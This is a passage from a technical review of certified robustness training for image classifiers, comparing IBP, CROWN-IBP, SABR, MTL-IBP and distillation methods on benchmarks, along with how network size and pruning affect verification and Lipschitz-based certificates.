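| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| TAPS | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.58 |
| STAPS | 77.05 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP beats IBP by 8.4 points of certified accuracy and 11.3 points of natural accuracy. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is also higher than IBP's adversarial accuracy of 56.10%, which is an upper bound on IBP's robust accuracy. The MTL-IBP network is therefore more robust on the test images, and unsolved queries can't explain its lead.

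At 8/255, the lead in certified accuracy shrinks to 0.13 points, which is well within the variation between random seeds. The newer losses improved natural accuracy at this radius, by 5.8 points for MTL-IBP. On MNIST, all six methods are within 0.31 points of each other in certified accuracy at both radii.

Some of the progress reported earlier came from comparisons with weak baselines. On MNIST at perturbation radius 0.3, the published certified accuracy was 93.10% for IBP and 93.62% for the best newer methods, so IBP had about 8% more certified errors. In CTBENCH, IBP has about 2.5% more certified errors than the best method. IBP scored 93.18% in CTBENCH's code with the published settings and 93.80% after tuning, so tuning accounts for most of its gain.

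CROWN-IBP has tighter bounds than IBP but does worse at 8/255, by 2.7 points. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work that explains such results by noting that tighter bounds can make the loss jump or change sharply when the weights change slightly, which makes it harder to minimize with gradient descent.

A possible reason the methods' results converge at large radii is that the newer methods worked best there when they were much closer to plain IBP. On CIFAR-10, the best weight α for MTL-IBP rose from 0.01 at 2/255 to 0.5 at 8/255, and SABR's best λ rose from 0.1 to 0.7.

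### Better scores, harder proofs

The newer training methods also depend more on a strong verifier. Mao and colleagues checked their CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with MN-BaB and two faster, incomplete verifiers. The table gives the certified accuracy from each verifier.

| Training | Verified with intervals | Verified with CROWN-IBP bounds | Verified with MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
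| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

Verifying with intervals instead of MN-BaB exactly reverses the ranking of the training methods. Intervals alone can prove almost all of the provable robustness of the IBP network but almost none of that of the MTL-IBP network, which is more robust. IBP is therefore the better choice for someone who can only run interval proofs, even though it comes last in the benchmark.

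### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Most of these methods have a setting, such as α or λ, that trades natural accuracy for certified accuracy. A paper that reports one network per method shows only one trade-off for each, and different papers choose different trade-offs. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare sets of networks. They keep a network in the set if no other is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one. For example, a network with 80% natural and 60% certified accuracy and another with 75% and 64% would both stay, but one with 74% and 63% would drop out because the second is better on both. The accuracies of the remaining networks form a trade-off curve, or Pareto front.

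They ran 300 training trials for each method and benchmark, using an optimiser that picks new settings based on earlier results. They scored the trials with incomplete verifiers and then ran α,β-CROWN on the most promising networks. The table shows the points they selected for comparison with CTBENCH, again with natural accuracy first.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
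|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 80.15 / 64.44 | 56.06 / 34.26 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

Among the older methods, CROWN-IBP at 2/255 changed the most, gaining 8.7 points of natural accuracy and 3.8 of certified accuracy. The different verifier can't explain the certified gain, because the new certified accuracy of 60.94% is above the CTBENCH network's adversarial accuracy of 57.28%, and no verifier could have proved more than that. The same argument applies to MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet, where the new certified accuracy of 30.67% exceeds the old adversarial accuracy of 28.49%.

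Kaulen and colleagues attribute the gains of the older methods to better tuning. The original IBP method began training with the ordinary loss on unaltered images and gradually shifted to the interval loss, but later work dropped this step. Restoring it, often with more weight on the ordinary loss, was among the most important changes for both IBP and CROWN-IBP. Tuning may not explain all of CROWN-IBP's gain on CIFAR-10, however. CTBENCH used a faster version that bounds the loss directly, while Kaulen and colleagues went back to the slower version because it generally performed better.

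The advances of recent years are reportedly less pronounced than earlier papers suggested, especially at larger radii. At 2/255, MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy fell from 7.3 to 3.6 points. On TinyImageNet, however, its lead over IBP grew from 7.9 to 9.1 points because better tuning helped MTL-IBP more. SABR and MTL-IBP are the only methods on the combined curve for either benchmark. SABR tends to have higher natural accuracy, and MTL-IBP higher certified accuracy.

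At a radius of 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined curve. The highest certified accuracy in either benchmark's table is 35.41%, compared with 34.97% for the version of IBP published in 2021. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, retuned IBP reached 94.00%, slightly above MTL-IBP's 93.73%. The conclusion that progress at large radii has stalled seems right for these datasets and this family of methods.

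The search may have undervalued MTL-IBP at 2/255, because it used incomplete verifiers to choose settings and could easily have discarded those whose robustness only branch and bound can prove. Among the ten MTL-IBP networks on that curve, the rank correlation between certified accuracy from the incomplete and the complete verifier was only 0.33. That fits the CTBENCH result, where incomplete methods proved little about the best network.

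### Tuning on the test set

Kaulen and colleagues tuned their settings on the test images, which they describe as a common practice in the field but clearly problematic. CTBENCH did the same. This favors settings that scored well by luck, as does publishing the best of several seeds. If 100 settings were equally good and their scores varied by 0.42 points, which is the seed noise at 2/255, the best would score about one point above the average.

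To measure the effect of tuning on the test images, they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images as a validation set. At 2/255, every resulting curve was strictly worse on the test images than the curve tuned on them directly. At 8/255, this was true almost everywhere. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance.

The direction of this effect is convincing, but its size is less certain. If the networks trained on only the remaining four fifths of the images, some of the drop would come from having less training data. The scores in both tables above are probably too high, but comparisons between methods should be less affected because all the methods had the same advantage.

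The curves also reflect luck in training, because the search trained each network only once. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected settings with three seeds, some turned out to be worse than others on both accuracies. They treat differences of less than half a point as insignificant.

### Propagation tightness

*CTBENCH* also examines why some certified networks do better than others. One of its measures comes from *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023). For a given ball and output, propagation tightness compares the narrowest interval that contains every value the network can produce with the interval that IBP computes:

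τ = (width of the narrowest correct interval) / (width of the IBP interval).

IBP is exact when τ = 1, and its bounds are extremely loose when τ is near 0. The toy network's margin actually ranges from 0 to 1, but IBP gives a range of −2 to 3, which is five times as wide, so τ = 0.2. Changing the weights to 0 and −1 raises τ to 1 without changing the function.

Mao and colleagues found that at small radii (0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10), certified accuracy fell consistently as the tightness of the networks' bounds rose, and the best networks had a tightness close to 0. At larger radii (0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10), the relation was much less clear. Networks with similar tightness could have quite different certified accuracies, and the best network wasn't necessarily the least tight. Networks trained for the larger radii were also much tighter overall.

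A likely explanation is that forcing the intervals to be tight restricts the weights. At a small radius, a strong verifier can verify networks even when the intervals are loose, so the restriction's main effect is lower accuracy. At a large radius, a network trained without this restriction becomes too hard to verify.

This correlation comes from only a few networks per setting, which differ in many ways besides tightness. A better test is to change only α or λ. Mao and colleagues did this for SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Reducing the interval part of the loss at first raised both natural and certified accuracy. Reducing it further continued to raise natural accuracy but sharply lowered certified accuracy.

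These experiments are good evidence that the strength of the interval loss affects certified accuracy. They don't show that tightness is the reason, because changing α or λ also changes the network's weights, unstable neurons and robustness.

### Unstable and active neurons

The number of unstable neurons is more directly linked to how hard a proof is, because branch and bound splits on them. Counting them exactly is NP-complete, so Mao and colleagues sampled 50 perturbed copies of each image and counted the neurons that switched between on and off. Sampling can miss some unstable neurons, so the count is a lower bound.

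On MNIST, both adversarial and certified training left far fewer unstable neurons than standard training, and certified training left the fewest at the radius used in training. At ε = 0.1, the IBP network had about a third as many unstable neurons as a network trained with EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training than PGD. Having fewer unstable neurons is a plausible reason why verifiers can prove so much more about certified networks.

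Among networks with certified training, though, fewer unstable neurons don't mean higher certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 0.97% of neurons were unstable in sampling for the IBP network and 1.53% for the MTL-IBP network, which has the higher certified accuracy. Across the six methods, the rank correlation between the unstable share and certified accuracy is 0.89, so networks with higher certified accuracy tend to have more unstable neurons. Their looser training allows both more instability and more robustness, and MN-BaB can handle the extra splits.

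The ReluSplitter rewrites show that unstable neurons make proofs harder, but training a network to have fewer of them doesn't by itself make the network more robust.

Mao and colleagues also measured the share of neurons active on unaltered images. IBP training tends to switch neurons off, because a neuron that is off throughout the ball outputs 0 and adds no interval error. Researchers had assumed this wastes capacity and hurts accuracy. With standard training, about 43% of neurons are active on MNIST and 36% on CIFAR-10.

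The results show no simple relationship between the number of active neurons and accuracy. On MNIST at radius 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP had fewer active neurons than IBP but better natural and certified accuracy. At 0.3, they had more active neurons than IBP. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified methods kept more neurons active at the larger radius. Mao and colleagues suggest that adapting the number of active neurons to the task could be crucial, but their evidence is only correlational because they didn't vary the share of active neurons independently.

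### Which parts of the image the proofs use

An earlier study, *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Singh and Singh, 2023), examined which pixels the proofs depend on. It started from the interval that a verifier computes for each neuron in the last hidden layer. Its algorithm, SuPFEx, removes neurons from the final calculation as long as the proof still works. SuPFEx needs few calls to the verifier because it first keeps the half of the neurons that seem most important and checks whether they are enough for the proof.

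On MNIST at ε = 0.02, the proofs needed very few of each network's neurons. The average was 2.2 of 256 for a standard-trained network, 5.6 of 1,000 for a PGD-trained network, and 5.8 of 128 for a CROWN-IBP-trained network.

Banerjee and colleagues then mapped which pixels most influenced the most important neuron, averaging over 100 random points in the ball. For standard networks, the maps included many background pixels as well as the object. PGD networks relied less on the background. The maps for CROWN-IBP networks left out most of the background but also some meaningful parts of the object. Networks trained with COLT, a 2020 method that combines adversarial and certified training, had the clearest maps.

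The CROWN-IBP maps fit the idea that strong interval training removes useful information along with fragile information, which would lower natural accuracy. But the evidence is fairly weak, because the networks came from different public collections and had different sizes, and the comparison relies on looking at example images. Treating background pixels as irrelevant is also questionable for digits, where an empty gap can distinguish a 3 from an 8. In a somewhat better controlled comparison within PGD and COLT, the most important neuron depended on fewer parts of the image when the training radius rose from 0.1 to 0.3.

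### Does certification have to cost accuracy?

Both benchmark papers describe a trade-off in which higher certified accuracy often means lower natural accuracy. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, natural accuracy falls only slightly, from 99.50% with standard training to 99.18% with MTL-IBP. Mao and colleagues attribute the small drop to the network having enough capacity for the task.

On harder datasets, some of the apparent trade-off between standard and verified accuracy came from the training methods. Switching from IBP to MTL-IBP at a perturbation radius of 2/255 improved both accuracies, and so did retuning CROWN-IBP. A real trade-off begins only when no available change improves both, and the published networks were often far from that point.

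Recent work tries to recover more accuracy by distillation, in which one network, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, propose a method called AD-CERT:

1. Train a teacher with adversarial training, which gives good natural accuracy but few proofs.
2. Attack the student on each training image.
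3. Compare the student's class probabilities on the attacked image with the teacher's on the unaltered one.
4. Add the student's interval loss, with weight α.

The loss is

(1 − α) × KL(teacher on x ‖ student on attacked x) + α × interval loss,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP. The ordinary attack loss always falls as the margin grows, so it keeps pushing for larger margins. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target instead. If the teacher gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 5%, the target difference between the student's two scores is log(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

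The table compares AD-CERT with CC-DIST, another 2026 distillation method, in which the student copies the teacher's internal features. Each cell gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (AD-CERT's teacher) | 88.67 / about 0 | 73.55 / about 0 | 46.78 / about 0 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
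| CC-DIST | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |

Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT has the best certified accuracy among ReLU networks on all the benchmarks, but they compare it with the CTBENCH scores, not the retuned ones. On TinyImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP has 2.5 points more certified accuracy than AD-CERT and only 0.3 points less natural accuracy. CC-DIST, however, has 1.7 points more natural accuracy and 0.5 points more certified accuracy than the selected SABR network on that dataset. Distillation therefore seems to improve the trade-off a little, mainly by raising natural accuracy.

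AD-CERT's lead over CC-DIST in certified accuracy is 0.3 to 0.5 points, about the size of the seed noise in CTBENCH. Melis and colleagues found a lead of 5.4 points in their own controlled comparison at 2/255. But they ran CC-DIST with AD-CERT's settings and a different teacher from the original, and it scored 59.80% instead of the published 64.60%. CC-DIST looks like another under-tuned baseline here, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could reduce the gap.

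The remaining loss of natural accuracy depends strongly on the perturbation radius. On CIFAR-10, standard training reaches a natural accuracy of 91.27%. At 2/255, the teacher is 2.6 points below that, and the AD-CERT student is another 9.5 points lower. At 8/255, the teacher is 17.7 points below standard training, and the student is another 19.9 points lower. These figures only roughly separate the accuracy lost by making a network robust from the accuracy lost by making its robustness provable, because nobody knows the teachers' true robustness.

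These comparisons also do not show that the remaining loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Melis and colleagues also list SortNet, a network whose specialised architecture limits how fast its output can change. At 8/255, SortNet has a natural accuracy of 54.84%, about the same as CC-DIST, but a higher certified accuracy of 40.39%. Since SortNet does better on the same images, the limit of about 36% for the interval-trained networks must come from their architecture or training method.

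## Controlled comparisons of network size and architecture

The comparisons of training methods used the CNN-7 architecture for nearly every network. A few other experiments vary the network's size or shape while keeping the dataset, radius and training method the same. Network size can affect certified accuracy in two ways. A larger network can represent more complicated functions, which may make it more robust, but it also gives the verifier more neurons to bound and split.

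### Why interval error grows with depth

Interval bounds lose precision wherever terms with opposite signs cancel in the real network. Take a network without ReLUs in which every layer computes the sum and the difference of two numbers:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂

y₁ = h₁ + h₂, y₂ = h₁ − h₂.

Here y₁ is 2x₁, so if each input can move by ε, y₁ can move by 2ε. Interval arithmetic treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, each able to move by 2ε, which gives 4ε for y₁, twice the true value. With two more layers of the same kind, the true value is 4ε and the interval value is 16ε. Each further pair of layers doubles the ratio between the two, so after six layers the intervals are eight times their true width.

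*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* gives the general rule for stacks of weighted sums without ReLUs. If the layers have weight matrices W₁ to W_L, then

true radius = |W_L ⋯ W₁| ε, interval radius = |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε,

where the bars make every entry of a matrix positive. The first formula multiplies the matrices before it removes the signs, so terms can cancel. In the second formula nothing can cancel.

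Before training, the weights are random, so in a two-layer network with d hidden neurons, each entry of the combined matrix is a sum of d terms with random signs. The true radius then grows like √d and the interval radius like d. The ratio of the true radius to the interval radius, called the propagation tightness, is about √(π/(2d)). For d = 500 this is 0.056, so the intervals are about 18 times too wide. Quadrupling the width to 2,000 makes them about 36 times too wide.

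Extra depth loosens the bounds far more. For L layers, the tightness is at most the two-layer value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. With six layers and 500 neurons in each hidden layer, the intervals would be more than 5,000 times too wide. Untrained CNN-7 networks with ReLUs follow the same trends. IBP training can make the bounds tight again, but it does so by restricting the weights, and deeper networks start with much looser bounds.

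### Deeper and wider networks with certified training

To test the effect of depth, the same team used IBP to train convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The share of training images that interval bounds could prove robust rose with depth up to seven layers and then fell. Extra layers should make it easier to fit the training images, so the fall suggests that the restriction on the weights had begun to outweigh the extra capacity. The experiment used only training images and interval bounds, so it doesn't show how robust the deepest networks are on new images or how many more images a stronger verifier could prove robust.

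As the team widened CNN-7 from half to 16 times the standard width, the same measure kept rising, with diminishing returns. They then compared standard and wider networks on test images, using MN-BaB with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One of the training methods, IBP-R, adds a light interval penalty to adversarial training.

| Dataset and ε | Training | Width | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
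|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 1× → 4× | 98.83% → 98.86% | 98.10% → 98.23% |
| | SABR | 1× → 4× | 98.99% → 98.99% | 98.20% → 98.32% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 1× → 4× | 97.44% → 97.66% | 93.26% → 93.35% |
| | SABR | 1× → 4× | 98.82% → 98.48% | 93.38% → 93.85% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 1× → 2× | 67.93% → 68.06% | 55.85% → 56.18% |
| | IBP-R | 1× → 2× | 78.43% → 80.46% | 60.87% → 62.03% |
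| | SABR | 1× → 2× | 79.24% → 79.89% | 62.84% → 63.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 1× → 2× | 47.35% → 47.83% | 34.17% → 33.98% |
| | SABR | 1× → 2× | 50.78% → 51.56% | 34.12% → 34.95% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 1× → 2× | 25.33% → 25.40% | 19.46% → 19.92% |
| | SABR | 1× → 2× | 28.63% → 28.97% | 21.21% → 21.36% |

The team reports that widening the network improved certified accuracy in all settings, but certified accuracy fell by 0.19 points with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The average gain over the 11 comparisons is 0.36 points. Most of the individual gains are too small to trust on their own, because the seed noise in *CTBENCH* implies a standard error of about 0.6 points for the difference between two networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Their direction is more convincing, because if width made no difference, the wider network would do better in at least 10 of 11 comparisons only about 0.6%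 of the time. The average gain is still small given that doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights in most convolutional layers.

For the IBP networks, the gains probably reflect robustness, because IBP training leaves few images undecided. For SABR, they could reflect either robustness or easier proofs. However, wider networks tend to be harder to verify, as with the wide CNN-7 in the 2026 competition, which had unsolved images, so a fixed time limit may hide part of the benefit of width.

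Width mattered much more when the original network was small. The team also trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers on MNIST, using IBP at ε = 0.1. Widening the layers from 100 to 400 neurons raised natural accuracy from 85.70% to 90.31% and certified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89%. Tightness fell from 0.871 to 0.803, so the intervals became looser. More inputs were certified despite this, which suggests that the network itself became more robust.

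The benefit may not carry over to other kinds of training. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* cites earlier work on adversarial training in which wider networks had better natural accuracy but were less stable under perturbation.

### Smaller and deeper alternatives to CNN-7

In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues compared the five-layer CNN-5 with CNN-7 on MNIST at ε = 0.3. With IBP training, CNN-5 failed verification on 151 more test images than CNN-7. The gaps were similar with SABR (793 failures against 632) and MTL-IBP (746 against 610). CNN-7's verified accuracy is therefore 1.4 to 1.6 points higher, a difference more than ten times the variation between random seeds in that setting. The smaller network should be easier to verify, so most of this difference is probably due to CNN-7 being more robust.

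The lead over an even smaller network is larger. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a four-layer convolutional network in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* had a certified accuracy of 51.3% with IBP and 57.7% with SABR, about five points below the standard-width CNN-7 networks in the table. At 8/255, the difference was about three points. The verifier had only 200 seconds per image for the four-layer network, which could have lowered the certified accuracy of the SABR version.

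All these comparisons share a weakness, because researchers developed most of the training settings on CNN-7. Kaulen and colleagues avoided it by running their full search for settings separately on CNN-5, CNN-9, and a narrow and a wide CNN-7, for each of four training methods. The narrow version has half as many filters per convolutional layer as the standard one, and the wide version has twice as many. CNN-5 has two fewer convolutional layers than the standard CNN-7, but its results don't isolate the effect of depth because it also shrinks the image twice instead of once, which leaves its largest layer with a quarter as many weights.

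On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the wide CNN-7 offered very strong trade-offs between natural and certified accuracy with every method. But more than half of the best SABR networks, particularly those with high certified accuracy, were ordinary CNN-7s. Three ordinary CNN-7s were also among the best MTL-IBP networks, and one CNN-5 was among the best for both MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues mention no CNN-9 among the best networks, which fits the earlier finding that accuracy peaks at seven layers.

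The experiment is preliminary, and its limit of 300 seconds per image may favour smaller networks. The hardware could also process only half as many branches at once for the wide CNN-7 and CNN-9 as for the other networks. With IBP training, verification took an average of 4.7 seconds per image for the wide networks and 2.2 seconds for CNN-5. With SABR, it took 21.4 and 10.6 seconds. Size isn't the only factor, because with MTL-IBP the narrow CNN-7 took 16.6 seconds and the wide one took 14.0. Each average covers a different set of selected networks, with different trade-offs.

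### Size without certified training

Results differ for networks that were not trained to be easy to verify. *VNN* (Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar, 2024) tested six fully connected MNIST networks from an earlier paper with two incomplete verifiers on 200 test images. One verifier, ERAN, bounds each neuron with straight lines, and the other, SafeDeep, refines such bounds step by step. In the table, 5 × 100 means five hidden layers of 100 neurons, and the percentages are the shares of images proved robust at ε = 0.01.

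| Network | ERAN | SafeDeep |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 50 | 90.5% | 91.5% |
| 2 × 100 | 85% | 90.5% |
| 5 × 100 | 75.5% | 87% |
| 5 × 200 | 27% | 76% |
| 8 × 100 | 67% | 84% |
| 8 × 200 | 22.5% | 73% |

Doubling the width of the five-layer network lowers the share of images that ERAN proves robust from 75.5% to 27%, but most of this drop comes from ERAN's loose bounds. SafeDeep proves 76% of the images robust on the wider network, so ERAN fails to verify robust images that make up at least 49% of the total. SafeDeep's score falls by only 11 points when the width doubles, and a complete verifier might find a smaller difference or none.

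### Removing weights from a trained network

Baninajjar and colleagues wanted to make networks like these easier to verify without retraining them. Their method goes through the layers in order and solves a linear program for each one. The program looks for new weights and biases with the smallest possible sum of absolute values, which tends to set many of them to exactly zero. On a set of 200 validation images, the new layer must meet three conditions:

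- Every neuron that was on stays on, and every neuron that was off stays off.
- No neuron's output changes by more than a chosen tolerance, which is zero in the main experiment.
- The network still gives every image the same class.

A neuron in the first hidden layer has 784 weights and a bias, but the validation images impose only 200 conditions on them when the tolerance is zero. A linear program of this form always has an optimal solution with at most 200 nonzero values, so about three quarters of the neuron's weights can be zero.

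Some of those weights are harmful as well as unnecessary. A pixel near the edge of an MNIST picture is almost always 0, so its weight hardly affects ordinary images, and standard training does not push it to be small. But inside the ε-ball, that pixel can rise to ε. If a neuron has 100 such weights of size 0.1, then at ε = 0.02 they can together shift its input by up to 0.2. Setting them to zero tightens the neuron's bounds and removes a real way to attack the network.

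The table shows the share of images proved robust at ε = 0.02, before and after the change.

| Network | ERAN | SafeDeep |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 50 | 68.5% → 85.5% | 78% → 87.5% |
| 2 × 100 | 33.5% → 85% | 67.5% → 86.5% |
| 5 × 100 | 13.5% → 74.5% | 45% → 86% |
| 5 × 200 | 0.5% → 29.5% | 7% → 73% |
| 8 × 100 | 17.5% → 60.5% | 40% → 79% |
| 8 × 200 | 0.5% → 22% | 5.5% → 69% |

Natural accuracy stayed in the same range. Baninajjar and colleagues also report up to 76 times more verified images, but that factor comes from the 5 × 100 network at ε = 0.03, where the number of images ERAN verified rose from one to 76.

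To find out whether the networks had become more robust or only easier to verify, they ran Marabou, a complete verifier, on the 2 × 50 network. In each query, they checked whether perturbing an image could make the network classify it as one particular wrong digit. With 200 images and nine wrong digits per image, there were 1,800 queries, each limited to 600 seconds.

| | Proved robust | Refuted | Unsolved | Range for the truly robust share |
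|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 41 | 805 | 954 | 2.3–55.3% |
| Sparse network | 1,237 | 275 | 288 | 68.7–84.7% |

The ranges don't overlap, so the sparse network is more robust on these queries however the unsolved ones turn out. In 269 cases, Marabou found a counterexample for the original network and proved the sparse one robust, and the reverse never occurred. The sparse network was also easier to verify, with less than a third as many unsolved queries. The Marabou results are much stronger evidence than the scores from ERAN and SafeDeep, but they cover one very small network, and Baninajjar and colleagues don't state the radius. On the larger networks, more than 75% of the queries timed out.

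Sparsity alone doesn't bring these gains. The usual way to prune a network is to delete its smallest weights. Baninajjar and colleagues tested nine published versions of a 7 × 200 MNIST network with 10% to 90% of the weights deleted in this way, and none was easier to verify than the original. This method treats small weights on edge pixels and central pixels alike, although only those on central pixels matter for ordinary images.

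They also applied their method to small convolutional networks for medical signals, with one network per patient. The networks detected seizures in recordings of brain activity from 23 patients with epilepsy, and irregular heartbeats in 14 heart patients. The number of verified samples rose by a factor of up to 24 for seizures and up to 34 for heartbeats. These are the best cases on a curve, and such factors can be large just because the original count was close to zero. Average accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5% for seizures and rose from 91.5% to 92.0% for heartbeats. When the team instead deleted the smallest weights of the seizure networks until they were about as sparse as with their method, accuracy dropped to 68.4%.

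These results are from an earlier stage of the field, and a current verifier with branch and bound would probably prove many more images robust on the original networks, leaving less room for improvement. Another way to simplify a network is quantisation, which stores its numbers at low precision. Baninajjar and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which verification scaled better to quantised networks, with some loss of accuracy.

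### Layer types and activation functions

The experiments so far changed the number of neurons or weights but not the type of layer, and all the networks used ReLU. The closest comparison of layer types is between MNIST networks trained with IBP at ε = 0.1. The standard CNN-7 has a certified accuracy of 98.10%, while the widest fully connected network has a natural accuracy of only 90.31%. Certified accuracy cannot exceed natural accuracy, so the convolutional network must be more robust. The difference may not be due to layer type alone, because CNN-7 has more than 10 million weights and the fully connected network has about 1.1 million.

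Other designs have clearer effects on proofs than on robustness. Residual networks have shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. Suppose a block computes y = x − ½ReLU(x) for x in [0, 1]. The true range of y is [0, 0.5], but interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] − [0, 0.5] = [−0.5, 1], which is three times as wide. A verifier that keeps x as a symbol gets the exact range, because the ReLU is stable. Shortcuts can therefore loosen interval bounds much more than linear bounds.

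One split makes a ReLU linear on both sides, but a smooth activation function such as the sigmoid remains curved after any number of splits. Halving the interval reduces the gap between the curve and a straight line to about a quarter, so the bounds improve quickly but never become exact. They can still prove robustness when the margin is clearly above zero, though the proof may need more splits than it would for a ReLU network.

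Transformers add another difficulty because their attention layers multiply quantities that depend on the same input. For example, if x is in [−1, 1], the product x · x lies in [0, 1], but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1].

None of this shows whether a residual network, a sigmoid network or a transformer is more or less robust than a plain ReLU network. Competition results, including those on vision transformers, can't show this either, because of how the benchmarks filter their images. Comparing Le and Cao's residual networks with the convolutional networks that Bosman and colleagues measured doesn't isolate the effect of shortcuts, because the two studies also differ in training, hardware and time limit.

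### Why published networks can't settle the question

Comparing the verified scores of downloaded networks doesn't isolate the effect of their shape, because each network comes with its own training code, settings and stopping rule, and these can matter more. Mao and colleagues trained the same CNN-5 with the same settings in two codebases, apparently on MNIST at ε = 0.3. The IBP network had a certified accuracy of 92.88% in *CTBENCH* and 81.81% in the other codebase. The difference was 1.75 points for SABR and about one point for MTL-IBP.

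*CTBENCH*'s CNN-7, trained with IBP, reaches 93.80% at that radius. The difference between CNN-5 and CNN-7 is 0.9 points within *CTBENCH* but 12 points if the CNN-5 comes from the other codebase, and someone who made only the second comparison might credit the larger architecture for the difference.

Comparing a wide network from one paper with an ordinary network from another can also reverse a result, making width look harmful. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, widening CNN-7 fourfold raised certified accuracy with IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3 from 93.26% to 93.35%, but the ordinary CNN-7 in *CTBENCH* has higher certified accuracy than both. The same happens with SABR on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where the wide network reaches 63.28% and *CTBENCH*'s ordinary one reaches 63.61%.

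Bosman and colleagues measured critical ε values for 12 MNIST networks, but comparing these networks raises the same problem because their shapes and origins vary together. More precise measurements wouldn't separate the two effects, since the confounding comes from how the networks were trained.

Giving architectures "the same training" can mean using identical settings for all of them or tuning each one separately. Identical settings favour the architecture they were chosen for. In the test of the two codebases, CNN-5 was trained with CNN-7's settings. Separate tuning is fairer but takes a lot of computing time. For MTL-IBP alone, the search by Kaulen and colleagues took 182 hours for the narrow CNN-7 and 409 hours for the wide one, before any complete verification.

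## Networks certified through Lipschitz bounds or added noise

Branch and bound can take 1,000 seconds per image on a network with about 10 million weights, so it is far too slow for one with a billion. Two other kinds of certificate avoid this search. One comes from building a network that limits how fast its scores can change as the input changes, and the other from classifying many noisy copies of each input. Both work on ImageNet, but they mostly use a different norm to measure perturbations than the studies discussed so far.

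### The ℓ2 norm

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), so small changes to many pixel values add up.

Lipschitz networks are usually certified at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. On a CIFAR-10 picture, this allows an attacker to change one of the 3,072 values by 36 grey levels, or all of them by 0.65 of a grey level each. An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 limits each value to two grey levels, but all of them can change by that much at once, which gives an ℓ2 length of 2/255 × √3072, or 0.43. Each radius allows some changes that the other rules out, so a score of 70% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 cannot be ranked against 64% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

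### From a margin to a radius

Suppose a network's list of class scores has the Lipschitz constant L, with lengths measured in ℓ2. A perturbation of length δ then moves the list by a length of at most Lδ. The margin shrinks fastest if the true class's score falls by some amount t while the runner-up's rises by t. This movement has length √(t² + t²) = √2·t, so t is at most Lδ/√2, and the margin shrinks by at most 2t = √2·Lδ. The answer can't change before the margin reaches zero, which gives

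certified radius = margin / (√2 L).

With a margin of 1 and L = 1, the radius is 1/√2, or about 0.71. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for other norms. For ℓ∞, the √2 becomes 2.

This radius takes one evaluation of the network to compute and gives the certified accuracy at every ε without a search for each image. But it is only a lower bound on the critical ε, and the method never produces a counterexample.

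A large margin is weak evidence of robustness if L is unknown. Brau and colleagues plot an example in which an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which requires a margin of only 0.34 under the formula.

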